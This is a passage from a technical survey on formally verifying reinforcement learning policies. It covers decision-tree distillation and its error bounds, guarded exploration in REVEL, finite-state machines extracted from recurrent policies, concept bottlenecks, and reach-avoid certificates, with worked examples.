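By Boole's inequality, the sum in step 4 is at least the probability that any two drones collide. It came to 0.3%, and the limit was 1%. The team met all five safety requirements and 16 of the 18 requirements overall. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes:

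| Event | Tree model | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones capture a target together | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The differences are at most 0.6 percentage points for the three safety events and about 4 for the last two rows. The tree model's estimates are more pessimistic in every row. This may be partly because the model replaces some of each tree's actions with random ones, to represent cases where a leaf doesn't match the network.

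The 0.3% is not a proven limit, even for the trees. To analyse a pair of drones, PRISM needs a model of how the others behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. For seven drones, they calculate that estimation errors could add up to 1.68 percentage points. They say the total would stay below 1%, but adding this error to the computed probability of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. They acknowledge that their bounds are not provably conservative and suggest giving PRISM probability intervals instead of single estimates, which they expect would raise the five-drone figure to about 0.8%.

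Two other results conflict. Farooq and Iqbal count as satisfied a formula that requires the team to capture at least three targets with probability at least 70%, but they and their model give a probability of only 43.8% for capturing all the targets. There are only three targets and both formulas cover 200 steps, so the two probabilities should be equal. The networks' reported success rate of 73.8% fits the first formula better. The model may define at least one of these events incorrectly, so an engineer should resolve the conflict before relying on the other results.

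### The limit of distillation

Suppose a tree and a network disagree in a fraction *e* of the states that the tree visits during runs of *T* steps. To compare their failure probabilities, imagine running both from the same start with the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state, so one can fail where the other doesn't only after a disagreement. A run of the tree contains *eT* disagreements on average, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed the average number. Therefore

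|P_tree(failure) − P_network(failure)| ≤ eT.

With 0.1% disagreement over 100 steps, the failure probabilities can differ by at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Proving that the tree's failure probability is 0.3% would then establish only that the network's failure probability is at most 10.3%. This bound is close to the worst case, since the difference can reach 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 points, if disagreements are independent and each one is fatal to the network but not to the tree.

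For the drones, *e* is 2.1% and *T* is 200, so the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on simulation instead. The correct bound is probably larger, because the 2.1% applies to one drone and the team behaves like the original only when all five trees match their networks. At least one tree could disagree with its network in up to 10.5% of steps.

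For a result of 0.3% to show that the networks stay within a 1% limit, the bound could be at most 0.7 points. The whole team could then disagree in at most 0.0035% of steps. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreement.

The bound assumes that every disagreement decides whether the run fails, but many make no difference. In an extreme example from Bastani and colleagues, a simple policy that disagrees with the teacher in a single state earns nothing, while another that disagrees in every state but one earns almost the full reward. Their analysis also leads to an exact formula for the difference in failure probability. Each disagreement contributes the amount by which the tree's action raises the risk if the network takes over afterwards, weighted by how often the tree reaches that state, and the difference is the sum of these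 contributions over all steps. If no disagreement changes the risk by more than *c*, the bound becomes *ceT*. With *c* = 1%, it falls from the earlier 10 points to 0.1.

Farooq and Iqbal make a related argument when they report that only 7% of the disagreements occur within two cells of another drone. Counting only those would still give a bound of

0.021 × 0.07 × 200 ≈ 0.29,

and a disagreement farther away can also lead to a collision several steps later. To use the smaller bound, an engineer has to measure *c*, not just where the disagreements occur.

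### Deploying the tree or the network

The proof applies directly to the tree, so an engineer who deploys the network instead has to justify extending the proof to it. For the drones, nearly all of that justification comes from the simulation. If the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, that is good evidence that they meet the 1% limit under the same conditions, even without a tree.

Failures do not carry over reliably either. The solver's counterexample to the toy Pong tree did not defeat the network, and Bastani and colleagues point out that the network could have other undiscovered failures. A violation in the tree therefore only suggests where to test the network.

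The gap disappears if the tree and the network agree in every reachable state. For the taxi, an engineer can compare them in all 252. If they never disagree, *e* is 0 and the tree's verdicts also hold for the network, as they would for a circuit. However, a model checker can analyse the taxi's network directly, so here the tree only makes the policy easier to read. With continuous inputs, each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, and a verifier can try to prove that the network takes the leaf's action throughout the box. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so this would take 16 proofs. Some would probably fail near the edges of the boxes, where the tree's straight cuts only approximate the network's boundaries. The engineer would have to analyse those regions separately.

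*AEGIS-RL* builds a graph of the policy's behaviour from recorded runs and checks it against the formula with a model checker such as Storm. Because the graph may miss some failures, AEGIS-RL then searches for them, if the graph satisfies the formula, in states that seem risky and that the recordings rarely cover. During operation, it switches to a fallback policy when the estimated risk is too high. On tasks that included insulin dosing and two simulated robots, it found more violations than the methods it was compared with, but a search that finds none does not prove that the network is safe.

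When the tree performs nearly as well as the network, deploying the tree is the better choice. The case for the network is stronger when the tree performs much worse, or when the network receives camera images that a tree can't use.

### A network behind a proved guard

The engineer can also deploy the network and a program together. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, which lets a network *f* act whenever its action is provably safe and otherwise uses a simple program *g*. The proof relies on an inductive invariant φ, a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and that the system can never leave under *g*, whatever the environment does.

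One example is a water tank that overflows above level 10. Between 0 and 2 units of water flow in at each step, and a valve can drain up to 3. The program *g* always drains 2 units, so the level never rises, and φ can be all levels from 0 to 10. If the network proposes to keep the valve closed at level 7, the next level will be between 7 and 9. Both are in φ, so the guard allows the action. The same proposal at level 9 could raise the level to 11, so the guard rejects it and *g* drains 2 units. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the network proposes.

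A fixed guard of this kind can be overcautious, so REVEL improves it during training:

1. Start with a safe program and its invariant, written by hand.
2. Train a network to imitate the program.
3. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the guard checking every action.
4. Fit a new program to the combined policy, accepting only programs that a verifier can prove safe, and compute a new invariant.
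5. Repeat from step 2.

The programs consist of linear rules, each for one region of the state space, so the verifier never has to analyse the network. Anderson and colleagues report that the verifiers of the time failed to verify any network from their tasks within half an hour.

REVEL was tested on ten control tasks. DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, violated the safety requirement during training in eight of them, including nearly 5,000 times per run in a car-racing task. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven of the ten, so the guarantee often had little effect on performance. However, it made training slower. In eight tasks, computing new programs and proofs took an average of 87% of the training time.

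The guarantee depends on a worst-case model of the environment, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand for every task. Under that model, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero, a requirement that is stricter than most PCTL formulas and sometimes impossible to meet. If a rare gust of wind can crash a drone whatever it does, no invariant exists, even though the drone might easily satisfy a 1% limit.

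### Finite-state machines from policies with memory

Recurrent networks carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as memory, so their actions can depend on the past. Replacing this memory with a small number of states makes such a policy much easier to check. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this as follows:

1. Run the policy, and record its memory and the features it computes from each image.
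2. Train two small networks to compress these records into codes made of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the small networks into the policy, so that all its memory and observations pass through the codes. If performance drops, train the result to match the original policy's action probabilities.
4. Run the new policy, and list which memory code follows which for each observation code.
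5. Merge codes that behave identically.

The result is a Moore machine, in which each state has a fixed action and each observation selects the next state. Koul and colleagues tried four code sizes for each of six Atari games. The table gives the best-scoring machine, or the smallest one where several tied:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
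| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |

The machines show how each policy uses its memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the policy doesn't need memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation symbol, so these policies ignore the screen and play a fixed sequence of actions. This was not obvious from watching the Bowling policy play.

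In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never does, because the compression reproduced this rare situation badly. Accidents are usually rare too, so a machine can match a policy's ordinary behaviour and still omit the response that prevents an accident.

Koul and colleagues did not check any formulas, and their observation symbols have no names. Someone would still have to work out what each symbol means, for example which of Pong's ten symbols mean that the ball is approaching.

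Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, avoid this problem by starting from a model with a finite set of observations. They extract a controller with a few memory states from the recurrent network, combine it with the model, and check whether the result satisfies the specification. If it doesn't, they look at the controller's choices in the states that matter for the violation. When these choices are nearly random, the network has probably not learned what to do there, so they train it on more examples from those states. When the choices are definite but wrong, they give the controller more memory.

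In their example, three states look identical, and the specification requires the policy to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choice is definite, so the method adds a second memory state, which lets the new controller alternate between up and down and satisfy the specification.

On the largest task, a grid with moving obstacles and 160,000 states, the extracted controller had nine memory states and a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without a collision. A controller with a hand-designed memory reached 0.96. PRISM-POMDP, one of two near-optimal solvers Carr and colleagues compared against, ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Their description of their results as within 2% of the optimum is too favourable, because on two of the smaller tasks the controller's cost was 9% and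 10% above that of the other solver, SolvePOMDP. The verification result is exact for the given model as long as the engineer deploys the controller instead of the recurrent network.

### A layer of named concepts

Trees and programs need inputs with a meaning, which camera images do not provide. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose entries are named quantities, placed so that all information must pass through it on the way to the action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use two such layers for Atari games:

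1. An object extractor turns each image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities.
4. VIPER distils that network into a decision tree, which makes the final decisions.

The tree's only inputs are named quantities, so every decision is a series of tests on them, whereas a network may not use the concept being probed for. An engineer could write a formula about the distance between the ball and the paddle and compare it with the tests in the tree.

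The policies scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks in all nine games, and slightly better in five. In Pong, the tree showed that the policy was mostly following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the paddle and ball have a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the scores of both the tree and the ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels influenced the ordinary networks had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as the paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the policy, it played well whether the opponent was visible or not.

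A model checker run only on the standard game would have missed this fault, because following the paddle is a good strategy there. The named concepts led the researchers to test the policy outside the original environment.

Delfosse and colleagues do not prove any properties, and they read the objects from the game's internal memory, a nearly perfect source. To imitate a real extractor, they left out 5% of the objects and added small errors to the positions. The policies still learned to play about as well in every game except Kangaroo, but this test used the small networks rather than the trees. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces this source with an extractor that learns to find objects without labels. A proof about the tree would still not cover any image in which the extractor misses something important, and a proof that relies on an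 imperfect probe has the same limitation.

### Certificates learned with the policy

Finally, an engineer can keep the network as it is and train a second function that proves it safe. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced such a function for the requirement to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region. It is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. In the definition that Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, give, it assigns a number V(x) ≥ 0 to every state *x* such that:

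- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

To see how this bounds a probability, stop each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches λ. V starts at no more than 1 and its expected value never rises, so its expected value when the run stops is also at most 1. If *p* is the probability that V reaches λ, this expected value is at least *p*λ. Therefore

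pλ ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ 1/λ.

The run must also stop eventually. V falls by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative, so the average run lasts at most 1/ε steps. With λ = 100, the policy satisfies P≥0.99 (safe U target).

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor starts at position 1. Its target is position 0, and positions 4 and above are unsafe. At each step it moves one place towards the target with probability 0.9 and one place away with probability 0.1. Let V be 3^(k−1) at position *k*:

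| Position | 0 (target) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Expected V after the next step | – | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 16.2 |

V falls on average everywhere outside the target, so the probability of reaching position 4 before the target is at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The true probability is 0.12%, so failing to prove a 1% limit with one certificate does not show that the policy violates it. Using V = 8^(k−1) instead gives a bound of 1/512, or about 0.2%, which is low enough to prove the limit.

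Žikelić and colleagues show how to get a better bound from the same V. In the example, the expected value of V falls to 60% of its current value at every step, and the robot needs at least three steps to reach position 4. Dividing V by 0.6^t after *t* steps gives a quantity whose expected value also never rises, and at position 4 this quantity is at least 27/0.6³ = 125. The probability of reaching position 4 is therefore at most 1/125, or 0.8%, which is within the limit.

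Žikelić and colleagues handle longer specifications by splitting them into reach-avoid subtasks. They draw a graph in which each node is a region of states and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while avoiding certain states. Each path from the first node to the last is a way of satisfying the specification. The method trains a separate policy and certificate for each edge it needs, then follows a path whose combined probability is high enough.

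A taxi's job could consist of three edges: pick up the passenger, refuel, and drop the passenger off. If the policy for each edge succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in its starting region, the whole job succeeds with probability at least 0.99³, or about 97%. A 99% guarantee for the whole job requires about 99.67% for each edge, so tighter bounds matter more as the number of subtasks grows. Subtask graphs like this one can express sequences and choices, but not every temporal formula.

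Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an agent moves through nine rooms under random disturbances, and found that they had to split the specification. They train only to satisfy the specification, so there is no reward to compare with an ordinary policy's. An engineer who also wants high reward has to balance the two objectives during training.

The proof requires a known model of how the system moves and of the random disturbances. It must also show that the three conditions hold in every state, not just those seen in training. One can check a fine grid of states and bound how much V can change between neighbouring points, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

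The certificate applies to the deployed network itself, so there is no gap like the one between a tree and its teacher. But it does not explain the policy in a readable form. V shows which states are high-risk and that the network tends to move away from them, but V is usually a neural network too, and neither network shows which neurons are responsible.
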